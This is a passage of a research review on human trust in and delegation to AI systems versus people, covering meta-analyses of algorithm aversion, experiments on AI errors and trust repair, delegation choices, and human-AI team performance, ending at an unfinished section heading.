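*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) is a meta-analysis of 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It sorts the effects by whether people think AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether they think the task requires treating someone as an individual. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans, and by a wider margin (*d* = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection and sorting large datasets as examples of tasks where people favour AI,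 and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples where they resist it.

These averages are a poor guide to any single case. The supplement to the meta-analysis gives a range within which 80% of comparable new results should fall. For the conditions most favourable to AI, with outliers removed, that range is −0.14 to 0.67, so an experiment that met both conditions could still find a slight preference for people. The studies listed in the supplement all date from 2022 or earlier, so the meta-analysis, though published in 2025, describes reactions to the technology that existed before most people had used a chatbot, let alone delegated work to an agent.

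A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), focuses on consumers. Across 440 effects from 76,142 people, it finds a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21), which varies with the kind of product and how the studies labelled the AI. The paper argues that this resistance is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) describes one such artefact. Some experiments tell participants less about the algorithm's expertise than about the human's, which biases the comparison towards the human.

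The finance manager will therefore probably feel comfortable giving an agent the invoices and uneasy about giving it a colleague's appraisal. A patient or job applicant wants to be treated as an individual, whereas the manager is handing over a task on someone else's behalf. Her unease may reflect what the colleague would feel, and it is not evidence that the agent's appraisal would contain more mistakes.

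### Errors by generative AI

Two experiments from 2026 use systems closer to today's agents. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

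People bid less the more failures they saw, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. They bid 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a gap that could be chance. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable.

A chance at 50 cents is worth 45 cents if the tool works nine times out of ten and 25 cents if it works half the time, a difference of 20 cents, but the bids differed by only 6 cents. Participants wrote their own instructions in the bidding stage, so they may have expected success rates different from those they had watched. Even so, the result looks more like cautious discounting than like abandoning a machine after its first mistakes. When an agent adds a column wrongly, its supervisor has reason to check simple work she might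 otherwise have approved without checking, but participants in this experiment did not clearly treat errors on easy tasks as more serious than errors on hard ones.

Participants in that experiment saw the tool fail, but those in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) could not always tell when a chatbot was wrong. They answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the chatbot, which argued for an assigned answer. Its answers in the early conversations were always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the condition.

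When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the reliable chatbot 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so they had not learned to tell the two apart. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

The same manager may therefore trust an agent too little on one task and too much on another. She will see the agent's mistakes in a budget table if she compares it with the ledger. She has no ledger to compare a market analysis with, so her opinion of the agent might not change even after a year of wrong analyses. Checking a sample of them against an independent source catches errors in the sample and also gives her the feedback she needs to base her trust on the agent's record.

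### Whether the same error costs an AI more

In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska ran the most direct test of whether people punish machines more harshly than people for mistakes. They asked 212 participants to imagine buying plane tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares, with advice from either an AI algorithm or a human expert. In half the cases the participant followed advice that proved wrong, and in the other half they ignored advice that would have been right.

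Participants were more willing overall to consult the expert again than the AI. But following bad advice did not reduce their willingness to return to the AI significantly more than their willingness to return to the expert. This suggests that people are less willing to consult the AI to begin with, and do not react more strongly to its errors. The evidence is limited because the scenarios were hypothetical, everyone's decision ended badly, and the researchers excluded 154 of the 366 people they recruited.

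In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, which gave feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well, so the gap does not isolate the effect of being human. A good record also increased reliance on the AI more than on people. Because the comparison was with advisers who had been wrong half the time, this could equally mean that a poor record reduced reliance on the AI more. That fits the asymmetry found in 2015, although participants here still relied on the AI more than on people overall.

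In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a human adviser's mistakes lowered participants' trust in the adviser and their willingness to use that adviser again. These effects did not differ significantly whether an AI assistant intervened proactively, reactively or not at all.

Together, these experiments give little support to a general rule that people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after a single error. How far trust falls seems to depend on what people expected beforehand, whether they can see the error and who the alternative is. Blame is separate from trust, since a manager can keep using an agent and still hold someone responsible for the error.

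### Recovery after a correction

Most research on recovering from errors involves robots and chatbots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews experiments in which robots failed and then tried to win people back. Explanations, apologies and promises to improve worked best. Detailed explanations worked better than generic ones, and explanations were more effective when combined with an apology.

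Attempts to repair trust usually restore only part of it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes work by Esterwood and Robert, who had a robot fail repeatedly and tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations. None restored trust to its level before the first failure, possibly because the next failure came too soon.

Trust also depends on who corrects the mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot gave users false information, and then either the chatbot or an outside source corrected the error. Users accepted the correction equally well from either source, but the chatbot kept its reputation for honesty and expertise only when it corrected itself. Even then, some users trusted it less than they had before the error.

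None of these experiments included a human who made the same error and tried to repair trust in the same way, so they do not show whether trust in an AI recovers more slowly. They also measure trust, which is useful to a supervisor only if it follows reliability. An analyst who apologises for a wrong exchange rate may be embarrassed enough to check the next one, but an agent can apologise just as well without changing what it does next. Self-correction is better evidence because it shows that the agent found an error, but the supervisor still needs to know how many it missed.

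### From advisers to subordinates

The finding about control probably carries over to supervision. A manager can nearly always edit an agent's draft, so refusals should be rarer at work than in the 2015 experiments, where people could not change the model's forecasts. But unlimited editing can reduce accuracy. In the second round of the third study in the 2016 experiments, people who could change the model's forecasts freely were off by 20.3 percentiles on average, compared with 17.9 for those with a limit of 10 and 18.2 for those who left the model alone. A manager who rewrites every paragraph of a sound report may likewise be making it worse.

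Trust probably also depends on feedback when workers supervise AI agents, and may depend on it more when the supervisor has no answer of her own to compare with the agent's report.

Participants in these experiments could not tell the statistical model that it had misread the data and then see whether it did so again. Supervisors of an agent usually can and do, and this affects how much their trust should change after an error. Because an agent may repeat one misreading across a whole batch, a sharper fall in trust can be reasonable. A quicker recovery can also be reasonable once the manager has corrected the instruction and checked that the agent now follows it. It is unknown whether supervisors behave this way.

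Reassignment is closer to what the forecasting experiments measured. After an error, the manager must decide who writes the next report, and the sensible basis is each candidate's record on similar work. Participants in the 2015 experiments often saw both the model's record and the person's, and still chose the worse forecaster. They were also more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves, although this compares results from separate studies. If the same holds at work, a manager who has just found an agent's mistake is more likely to err by taking the report back and writing it herself than by giving it to the analyst.

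## Experiments on delegating a decision to an AI or to a person

A manager who takes a report away from an agent can write it herself or give it to the analyst. The forecasting experiments compared the model with one of these alternatives at a time. In other experiments, people can keep a decision, hand it to an AI or hand it to another person. Participants in most of these experiments kept a large share of their decisions but, contrary to what the term "algorithm aversion" would suggest, delegated more readily to an AI than to a person.

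### The risk of depending on another person

People tend to lose money by delegating too little to each other. Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, asked whether people are as reluctant to delegate to an AI. They drew on two ideas from research on human delegates. The *control premium* is the expected gain that someone will give up to make a decision themselves. *Social risk* is the risk of being harmed by another person's choice, which many people dislike more than an equal risk from chance. If a colleague's choice and a roll of the dice each had a one in ten chance of costing a manager her bonus, she might prefer the dice, because the colleague could have acted otherwise.

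In all three studies, people preferred to delegate to an AI rather than to a human, especially when the decision could lead to a loss. This fits the idea of social risk. A possible loss makes people more eager to stay in control and gives them more to resent if another person causes it, whereas they may not feel betrayed if an AI causes the same loss.

The third study also varied how much participants knew about how the delegate would decide. This transparency increased delegation to humans but not to AI. A plausible explanation is that people worry about a human delegate's motives or carelessness, but not an AI's, and a description of the process eases some of that worry. Alternatively, the description of the AI's process may not have helped participants judge whether it was any good. In either case, a firm that explains how its AI agents work may not get staff to use them more.

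These studies appeared in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Later experiments also found that people prefer to delegate to an AI rather than a person, but the results complicate the explanation.

### Distrust of machines or reluctance to let go

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) asked how far an apparent distrust of algorithms reflects discomfort with giving up decisions to anyone. They ran two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring, which involves judging people, and one on forecasting, which is analytical. The experiments also differed in the nature and number of decisions. Each participant stated separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. Participants used both agents too little, even when the researchers told them that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI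 than to the human.

An invented example shows why it helps to ask the same person about both an AI and a human delegate. Suppose a participant earns 10 on average when she decides alone and would earn 14 with either delegate. She will delegate to the AI only if she gains at least 5, and to a person only if she gains at least 7, so she turns both down and forgoes a gain of 4. A researcher who offered her only the AI might attribute her refusal to algorithm aversion. Her higher threshold for the human delegate makes that explanation unlikely.

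Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that much of what researchers call algorithm aversion may be a preference for decision autonomy. For example, if a finance manager doesn't use her AI agent and also delegates little to her human analyst, she may prefer to make decisions herself. A course on trusting AI might then not address why she leaves the agent unused.

The comparison measures the difference in people's willingness to delegate to an AI and to a person better than it explains why they are reluctant to delegate to either. The participant in the example may enjoy deciding, which is a preference for autonomy. Or she may doubt that the researchers' figures apply to her and believe that she earns 13 on her own instead of 10. That would be overconfidence, which feedback on her own results could correct.

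Overconfidence appears to make people less willing to delegate to an algorithm. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to hiring algorithms*, asked participants in the role of managers whether they wanted to choose between job candidates themselves or leave the choice to an algorithm. The managers preferred to choose themselves, and explaining how the algorithm worked did not change their minds. Feedback on how well they had hired made them more willing to use it, because on average they had overestimated themselves. The managers could not delegate to a person, so the experiment does not show whether they would have been just as reluctant to rely on a colleague.

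Asking participants about both an AI and a human delegate invites them to compare the two, and some may adjust their second answer to look consistent or open-minded. An experiment that gives each participant only one possible delegate avoids this problem.

### A donation with real consequences

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, used this second design in two studies with 5,639 participants. The decision was between two charitable donations. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation to buy a mosquito net for one child. Participants could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International to provide vitamin A for seven children. The choice resembles the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can let events take their course or intervene to help more people at the expense of fewer. The choice did not affect participants' own pay, and when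 the stakes were real, the researchers carried out the decisions of about one in ten participants.

Before choosing, half the participants could pass the decision to an AI, and the other half could pass it to another participant. The researchers gave no details about how either delegate would decide, and said that anyone who delegated would not learn which charity received the money. To avoid burdening the other person, the researchers would pick another participant at random and copy that person's choice.

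The first study involved 800 people, mostly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Of those who could delegate to an AI, 17% did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a person. The second study recruited more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, in samples representative by age and gender. Delegation rates were 27.8% for the AI and 18.3% for the person, and the gap did not differ significantly by country, age, gender or ethnicity.

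Each study also varied something about the decision itself:

| Version of the decision | Delegated to a person | Delegated to an AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Study 1: choose which charity receives a donation | 4.5% | 17.7% |
| Study 1: choose which donation to destroy | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| Study 2: hypothetical donation | 20.7% | 25.9% |
| Study 2: real donation | 15.9% | 29.7% |

In the first study, half the participants chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy. This focus on loss did not increase the AI's lead over a person, although Candrian and Scherer's results suggest it should have. Delegation to the AI hardly changed, and the rise in delegation to a person could be due to chance. The losses fell on children whom the participants would never meet, so people may react differently when they stand to lose something themselves. Still, people can prefer an AI delegate even when the decision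 isn't framed as a loss.

Real stakes had a larger effect, raising delegation to the AI by about four percentage points and lowering delegation to a person by about five, so the gap grew from 5 points to 14. Hüholt and Szech had predicted the first change but not the second. They suggest that people feel a duty to decide for themselves when the alternative is another human, but see an AI as a different kind of procedure. Many studies of attitudes to AI rely on imagined decisions, so they may underestimate how readily people would use it for real ones.

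Besides involving real money, the real version gave participants who kept the decision 20 seconds to choose a charity, whereas those who said they would keep the hypothetical decision never had to choose. Delegating the real decision therefore spared people some effort and time pressure. That could make delegation more attractive in general, but it cannot easily explain why the rates for the two delegates moved in opposite directions.

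### Reasons for choosing the AI

Participants in the first study explained their decision in their own words. Among those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and 19% wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. Because more people delegated to the AI, the number who gave responsibility as a reason was similar in both groups, at 13 for the AI and 12 for the person. Thirty people said the AI would decide better, compared with one who said this of the person. That difference accounts for about 70% of the gap between the number who delegated to the AI and the number who delegated to a person.

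They had no evidence for that belief. The researchers had trained the AI, a neural network, on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated the same sort of people who served as human delegates. Participants did not know this, and may have been thinking of ChatGPT or of no particular system.

Hüholt and Szech argue that the belief was partly self-serving. Most people would be uncomfortable admitting that they gave a decision about children's lives to a stranger to avoid making it themselves. Giving it to an AI is easier to justify if they can tell themselves that the AI is good at such decisions, which they can do because nobody knows quite how good it is. Behavioural economists call this *moral wiggle room*.

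In the second study, everyone rated AI's ability to make moral decisions on a five-point scale. Those who could delegate to an AI rated it 2.81 on average when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI 2.47 in both cases. People therefore raised their opinion of AI when they could delegate a real decision to it. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the difference is unlikely to reflect opinions they already held.

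The effect was small, though, at 0.17 standard deviations, and even the highest average was below the middle of the scale. Participants gave their ratings after deciding whether to delegate. Some may have talked themselves into using the AI before they decided, while others may have justified the choice afterwards. A manager who says she gave a difficult decision to an agent because it is more objective may have done either, or she may be right that it is more objective.

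The evidence on felt responsibility is harder to interpret because participants in the second study chose whether to delegate. Those who delegated reported about 0.76 points less responsibility on a five-point scale than those who kept the decision, and the difference was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. But people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to delegate.

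People were also more likely to delegate decisions they found difficult. In the second study, 17% of people who found the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult. This makes it less likely that people delegated out of indifference. The pattern could cause trouble at work, because a decision that is hard for a manager to make will often be hard for her to check.

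### When people prefer a human

Other experiments have found a preference for human decision-makers, often among the people affected by the decision. Dargnies and colleagues also found that participants in the role of workers more often chose a human manager than an algorithm to decide which of them to hire. FHV's *Are we delegating responsibility to AI?* (2026) describes work by Elena Freisinger and Sabrina Schneider on mass layoffs and plant closures. As Hüholt and Szech summarise it, people who imagined being laid off favoured a human, while those who had to make the decision on their own behalf were drawn to AI, mainly because it relieved them of responsibility.

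People deciding on someone else's behalf were less inclined to use the AI. Most supervisors decide on behalf of an employer, so they may be less willing than a firm's owner to let an agent choose whom to dismiss.

People affected by a delegated decision may also respond in ways that hurt the person who delegated it. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) used a version of the trust game, in which one player lends money and another decides whether to repay it. Lenders were more willing to delegate the lending decision to an algorithm than to a human. Borrowers were less likely to repay after any delegation, and the drop was larger after delegation to an algorithm, even though the financial incentives were the same. Borrowers explained that the lender had not made much effort or been much involved. Suppliers might likewise feel less obliged to do the finance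 manager a favour if an agent has handled all her correspondence with them, and she would not discover this by checking the agent's letters for mistakes.

Some results contradict the preference for AI delegates more directly. Antoniou cites an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2018) in which people were hesitant to delegate moral decisions to a machine. Hüholt and Szech found the opposite with a different moral decision. The studies used different tasks and took place in different years. Participants in the later experiments could have used chatbots at home, and Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that people may now trust AI more than they trust an average stranger. Nobody has repeated the 2018 experiment in a way that would separate these explanations.

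A third group of studies found little preference either way. Antoniou also cites Germann and Merkle (2023), whose participants cared about the returns on an investment but not much about whether a human or an algorithm managed it. In three experiments by Schaap and colleagues, 841 people chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers with different combinations of features. They showed little automatic aversion to algorithms and weighed the control they would lose against the benefits they would gain.

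### Dividing work between people and machines

Most of these participants had to either delegate a whole decision or keep it. Supervisors more often divide work, giving some invoices to the analyst and some to the agent. Economists can study this with *revealed preference*, which infers what people want from the choices they make when prices or returns change. If the agent earns the firm 12 for each task and the analyst earns it 10, a manager who gives the analyst half of 20 tasks gives up 20 in profit. A researcher can change the returns, observe how she reallocates the tasks, and estimate how much profit she will give up to employ a person or to avoid managing one.

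Aleksandr Alekseev, an economist at the University of Regensburg, applied the method to automation that needs a human alongside it. In *The Economics of Babysitting a Robot* (2020), he argues that a machine that helps workers but does the job imperfectly can make them worse off in ways their pay does not show. The important factor in his model is how much of the production process can be automated. His experiment measured people's preference for automation through their choices, and the results supported the model's predictions. An agent that does half a report and needs the manager to watch it might therefore be less welcome than its output suggests. The experiment predates current agents and concerns the value of working with a machine, not the choice between a machine and a human subordinate.

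Alekseev addressed the choice between delegating to a person and delegating to an AI in "Human–Machine Gap in Work Allocation", which he presented in June 2026 at the Berlin School of Economics' *Symposium on "AI and the Future of Work"*. Chen, Shan and Yang (2025) registered an experiment with a similar design, planned for 300 people, as *The Rationality of GenAI-Human Trade-Off*. Participants act as employers and divide tasks between two human workers, between a human and a generative AI, and between a human and a different generative AI. Each pair has 22 rounds with changing returns. Paid participants actually do the human share of the work, and commercial AI models do the rest.

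Including a pair of human workers in this design makes it easier to tell fairness from aversion to AI. An employer might give a less productive person some of the work because sharing it seems fair. If she does so with two humans, then doing the same with a human and an AI doesn't prove that she dislikes the AI. But if she gives some work to the weaker human and none to a weaker AI, she is treating them differently.

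The registration uses profit as the benchmark, which fits a one-time task with a fixed return. A real manager who gives the analyst more work than his output justifies may be training him. She would look biased by this measure, even if the training made her decision look sensible five years later.

### Strangers and subordinates

The human delegates in Hüholt and Szech's experiments were strangers whom participants would never meet, but the finance manager has worked with her analyst for years and knows that he is careful with leases and unreliable about deadlines. Candrian and Scherer found that people delegated more to a human when they could see how the human would decide, while seeing the AI's process made no difference. If ordinary acquaintance has a similar effect, the AI's advantage should be smaller among colleagues than among strangers, and may disappear. The analyst's training may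 also reduce that advantage, since a random participant has no special skill at choosing charities.

Workload, however, could favor delegating to an AI. In the donation experiments, delegating to a person gave that person nothing to do, and an additional test that stated this explicitly produced similar results. Hüholt and Szech expect that fewer people would have delegated to a human if it had created extra work. The analyst has limited time and may resent a tedious assignment late on a Friday, but the manager can give it to the agent without that worry.

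Experiments with repeated decisions suggest that people respond to an AI's record when deciding whether to delegate to it, though slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants delegated more when they thought the AI was more likely to be right. Their beliefs moved in the correct direction with new evidence, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would require. If the AI's results justified raising its estimated accuracy from 60% to 80%, a typical participant would raise it to about 70%. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes repeated games in which people were more likely to delegate to an AI again if it had earned them more money than they had earned by playing for themselves. Neither project included a human delegate, so it remains unclear whether people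 learn faster about a person or an AI.

The AI in these experiments was often unlike anything a supervisor would use. *A taxonomy of AI experiments* (Alekseev and Strobel, 2026) distinguishes experiments in which AI is only a label, experiments with a system that researchers built for the purpose, and experiments with commercial systems, either in a controlled setting or where people normally use them. Hüholt and Szech's study with real donations falls into the second category. Such designs give researchers close control over what the AI does but are less realistic. Participants reacted to the words "an artificial intelligence" without seeing any of its work, so the findings are best read as evidence about first impressions. A manager deciding whether to try an agent for the first time is in a comparable position, but one who has used it every day for months is not.

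The greatest difference is what happens after the handover. People who delegated the donation knew they would never have to look at the result, whereas the manager will read the report, put her name on it and answer the board's questions. An agent that was attractive because it spared people a difficult decision may be less attractive to her when she has to approve the decision.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people to choose between an algorithm and another participant for help with predictions, and told them that the two were equally accurate. Some participants had to accept the prediction, while others could monitor and adjust it. People chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to adjust its predictions increased their preference for it by 7 percentage points. Participants followed the algorithm's recommendations more closely than the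 other participant's, and they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. Allowing them to adjust the predictions made the final decisions worse.

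## Experiments on teams: handing over the right tasks and leading AI agents

A supervisor who is willing to delegate also has to hand over the right tasks. If the finance manager gives an agent the work it does well and keeps the work it would get wrong, the two can do better together than either would alone, but if she chooses badly, they may do worse than the agent alone. Most experiments on this choice pair one person with one AI system and include no human subordinate.

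### Hard images that looked easy

*Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiments, which date from 2018. Online workers earned five cents for each photograph they sorted into the right category, such as a breed of dog. There were 100 photographs, each with ten possible answers. Some workers could press a button to give a photograph to an AI image classifier, whose answer then counted as theirs. They knew how accurate the classifier was overall, but they never saw its answers.

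The researchers also reversed the roles, so that the classifier delegated to people. It passed a photograph to a person if its confidence score for its own answer was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. The researchers calculated the results afterwards by pairing the classifier with each of 146 people who had already sorted all the photographs.

| Arrangement | Photographs sorted correctly |
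|---|---:|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People could pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI passed photographs to people | 87.0% |

The small gain for people who could delegate may be due to chance. When the AI delegated, the pairs scored ten points higher than the 77% the AI scored alone, and only 3 of the 146 pairs scored below that 77%. The whole gain came from the photographs the AI passed to people, because it sorted the others exactly as before.

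In theory, people could have beaten every other arrangement by delegating well, but they misjudged which photographs were hard. They delegated the ones they found difficult and kept the ones they found easy, many of which were harder than they looked. Among the 59 photographs that at least 70% of people sorted correctly, workers delegated the harder ones more often, but difficulty had no clear effect on delegation among the other 41.

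Two further experiments tried to improve people's choices. In the first, with 604 people, half the participants learned after each of 50 photographs whether they had been right. The feedback did not change their accuracy on the next 50 or how many of those they delegated. Participants who could delegate did so for about a fifth of the photographs and got 76–77% right, compared with 71% for those who could not. Delegating a fifth at random would have raised accuracy only to about 72%, so they had some skill at choosing, but they did no better than the AI alone.

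In the second, 453 people rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. The researchers advised some of them to delegate everything they rated below 4. Those people delegated 34% of the photographs, compared with 13% without the advice, but their accuracy was 77% compared with 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the rule was applied automatically, accuracy was 78%. The rule could not help much because it depended on the same unreliable sense of certainty.

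The published version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022), attributes the problem to a lack of *metaknowledge*, meaning knowledge of what one does and doesn't know. It rejects algorithm aversion as an explanation because participants tried to follow the strategy and seemed to appreciate the AI's help. Persuading such people to trust AI more would lead them to delegate more photographs, but not to get better at choosing which ones. Because they misjudged their own ability, they would presumably make the same mistake when delegating to a colleague, although the experiments did not offer that option.

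These results are now mainly of historical interest. The 87% depended on the classifier's scores being a useful guide to when it was likely to be wrong. An agent that writes a budget report would need a comparable signal of its own uncertainty to refer the right problems to its supervisor. The photograph task also left out much of a supervisor's job, because participants could not check or correct the work they had delegated.

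### Knowing the task and knowing the AI

If people delegate badly because they misjudge difficulty, better information might help. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 240 people to predict whether individual Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on each person's age, education, occupation and working hours. Participants first decided whether to delegate each of twelve cases to an AI. They later answered all twelve themselves, so delegating saved them no work.

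One group could see how income varied with each characteristic. Another could see how accurate the AI was for people with different characteristics. A third group could see both, and a control group could see neither. The researchers then scored each participant's answers on the cases they had kept and the AI's answers on the rest.

When people had both kinds of information, this combined accuracy was 7.2 percentage points higher than in the control group. Income data alone added 1.7 points and the AI's record alone added 2.5, and either gain could be due to chance. Extra delegation alone cannot explain the 7.2-point gain. People with both kinds of information delegated about 0.7 more cases out of twelve than the control group, which would add only 5.7 points even if the AI got all of those cases right and the people would have got them all wrong. They must also have chosen better cases to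 delegate, answered the cases they kept more accurately, or both.

People who saw only the income data felt better able to do the task themselves, and delegated about 1.8 fewer cases than people who saw only the AI's record. Giving a finance manager accuracy figures for an agent may therefore lead her to delegate more without delegating better. She also needs to know what makes an account difficult, so that she can tell when her own judgement is likely to fail.

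### One impression for every task

The AI in that experiment had one job, but a manager may use the same agent for letters, spreadsheets and travel bookings. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that people revise their beliefs about an AI too slowly. It also tested whether they form a separate opinion of the AI for each task. The 240 participants used what they took to be one AI assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trip planning and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order, and saw the correct answer after every round.

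Participants carried their opinions of the AI from one task to the next. When a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten percentage points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was about three points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions thinking the AI was right 85% of the time, rather than 55%, would therefore start the grammar task, where the AI performed worst, with an estimate about nine points higher.

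The researchers treat any carry-over of trust from one task to another as irrational. That is too strict for real systems, because an agent that reads invoices accurately may well be better than average at reading contracts. But AI systems can be very good at one task and poor at a similar one, so a manager who has seen an agent write fifty good letters has learned little about whether it can value a lease. If she assumes it can, she is making a mistake she might also make with a human analyst who writes well. The experiment had no human assistant, so it does not show whether people generalise more from an AI's successes than from a person's.

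Participants' beliefs about the AI predicted delegation more strongly than their self-confidence did, but among people with the same beliefs about the AI, those with more self-confidence delegated less. Supervisors can therefore hand over the wrong tasks by misjudging their own ability, as Fügener and colleagues' participants did, or by judging the agent by its work on other tasks.

### Delegating some turns and keeping others

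In the bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people traded chips with help from an AI adviser, coach or delegate. They used the AI more often to compose offers, the more complicated task, than to accept or refuse them. They used it for 43–55% of the offers they made, depending on its role, but for only 26–29% of their replies to other players' offers.

When the adviser drafted an offer, players sent it unchanged 71% of the time. When they changed it, they made the trade smaller 49% of the time and larger 37% of the time. After hearing the coach's comments, only 31% revised the offer they had drafted. Zhu and colleagues call this a "human filter" and argue that it explains why groups gained more with the delegate, whose moves nobody could edit.

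The paper's figures only partly support this explanation. There were about as many accepted offers made with the AI's help in the adviser games as in the delegate games, and they created almost as much joint gain (3.20 per trade, compared with 3.29). The gap was larger for offers that players made without the AI, which created 2.68 per trade in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Good offers from delegates may have encouraged better offers from everyone else, or stronger players may have been more inclined to play by hand when the only help available was a delegate.

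The delegate's overall advantage is also uncertain. The increase in group gains is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for the three kinds of assistance tested (p = 0.10). The comparison groups without AI came from an earlier study. Time pressure may also have favoured the delegate, because players had 60 seconds per turn and waited about 11 of them for the AI, which left less time to consider the adviser's suggestions.

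In an office, we would call the human filter correction. The game measured success only in chips, so a smaller, more cautious offer looked like a loss. A finance manager who softens an agent's demand to a supplier may lose a little money this year but keep a supplier she will need later.

### The average result of combining people and AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, on whether people and AI do better together than apart. They measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

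The second result depends on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone (−0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
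| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that only people who are good at a task know when to overrule the AI. This resembles the metaknowledge problem in the photograph experiments. It also means that a supervisor who is bad at the task can make an agent's work worse.

But the meta-analysis contains very little evidence about delegation. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI provided input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided a job into parts beforehand and gave some to people and others to the AI. Their average result was positive (0.22), but the plausible range, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps. Because the division was already fixed, these experiments also did not test whether a supervisor would have divided the work well.

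The same researchers have since updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026, they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The findings are similar even though the two analyses share almost no studies.

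The update also found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That favours delegation over having both work on every part, but the finding is exploratory. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways, and the researchers did not correct for the number of factors they examined. They checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. Because they included only peer-reviewed work, the newest agents are probably underrepresented.

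People and AI agents can still do better together than either does alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 people and 16 AI agents played 24 question-answering games. The agents outperformed the human teams, but mixed teams did better still. The questions were designed to exploit known weaknesses of AI, which gave people plenty of chances to contribute. Supervising an agent is harder when the supervisor can't predict where it will fail.

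### A human partner or an AI partner

These averages compare a person who has an AI with a person working alone, so they do not show whether the finance manager would have done better with a second person. *Collaborating with AI Agents*, a set of field experiments by Ju and Aral, compares human-AI teams with all-human teams. The AI can edit text, choose images and send messages to its partner, so it can take over part of the job as a colleague would.

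Ju and Aral expect people to hand over more work to an AI than to a colleague, because they would have to negotiate with a colleague. But discussion between colleagues can improve the work. Two people who disagree about an image can talk until they find one they both accept, which may be harder for a person working with an AI.

They also argue that more delegation magnifies both the strengths and the weaknesses of the AI. If the AI writes well but has poor visual judgement, a team that leaves everything to it should produce better text and worse pictures. The team's work may also resemble everyone else's. The outcome depends on whether the tasks suit the AI, so how much a team delegates is a poor measure of how well it delegates.

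The comparison with human teams is rare and valuable, but it involves partners who are equals. A manager can tell an analyst to redo a chart, whereas teammates have to persuade each other, so managers should need to negotiate less even when the subordinate is human. Randomly assigning people to a human or an AI partner can show how the partner changes their behaviour, but it can't by itself show that delegating more improves the work, because people still choose how much to delegate and may delegate more when a task is easy.

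### Whether good leaders of people also lead AI agents well

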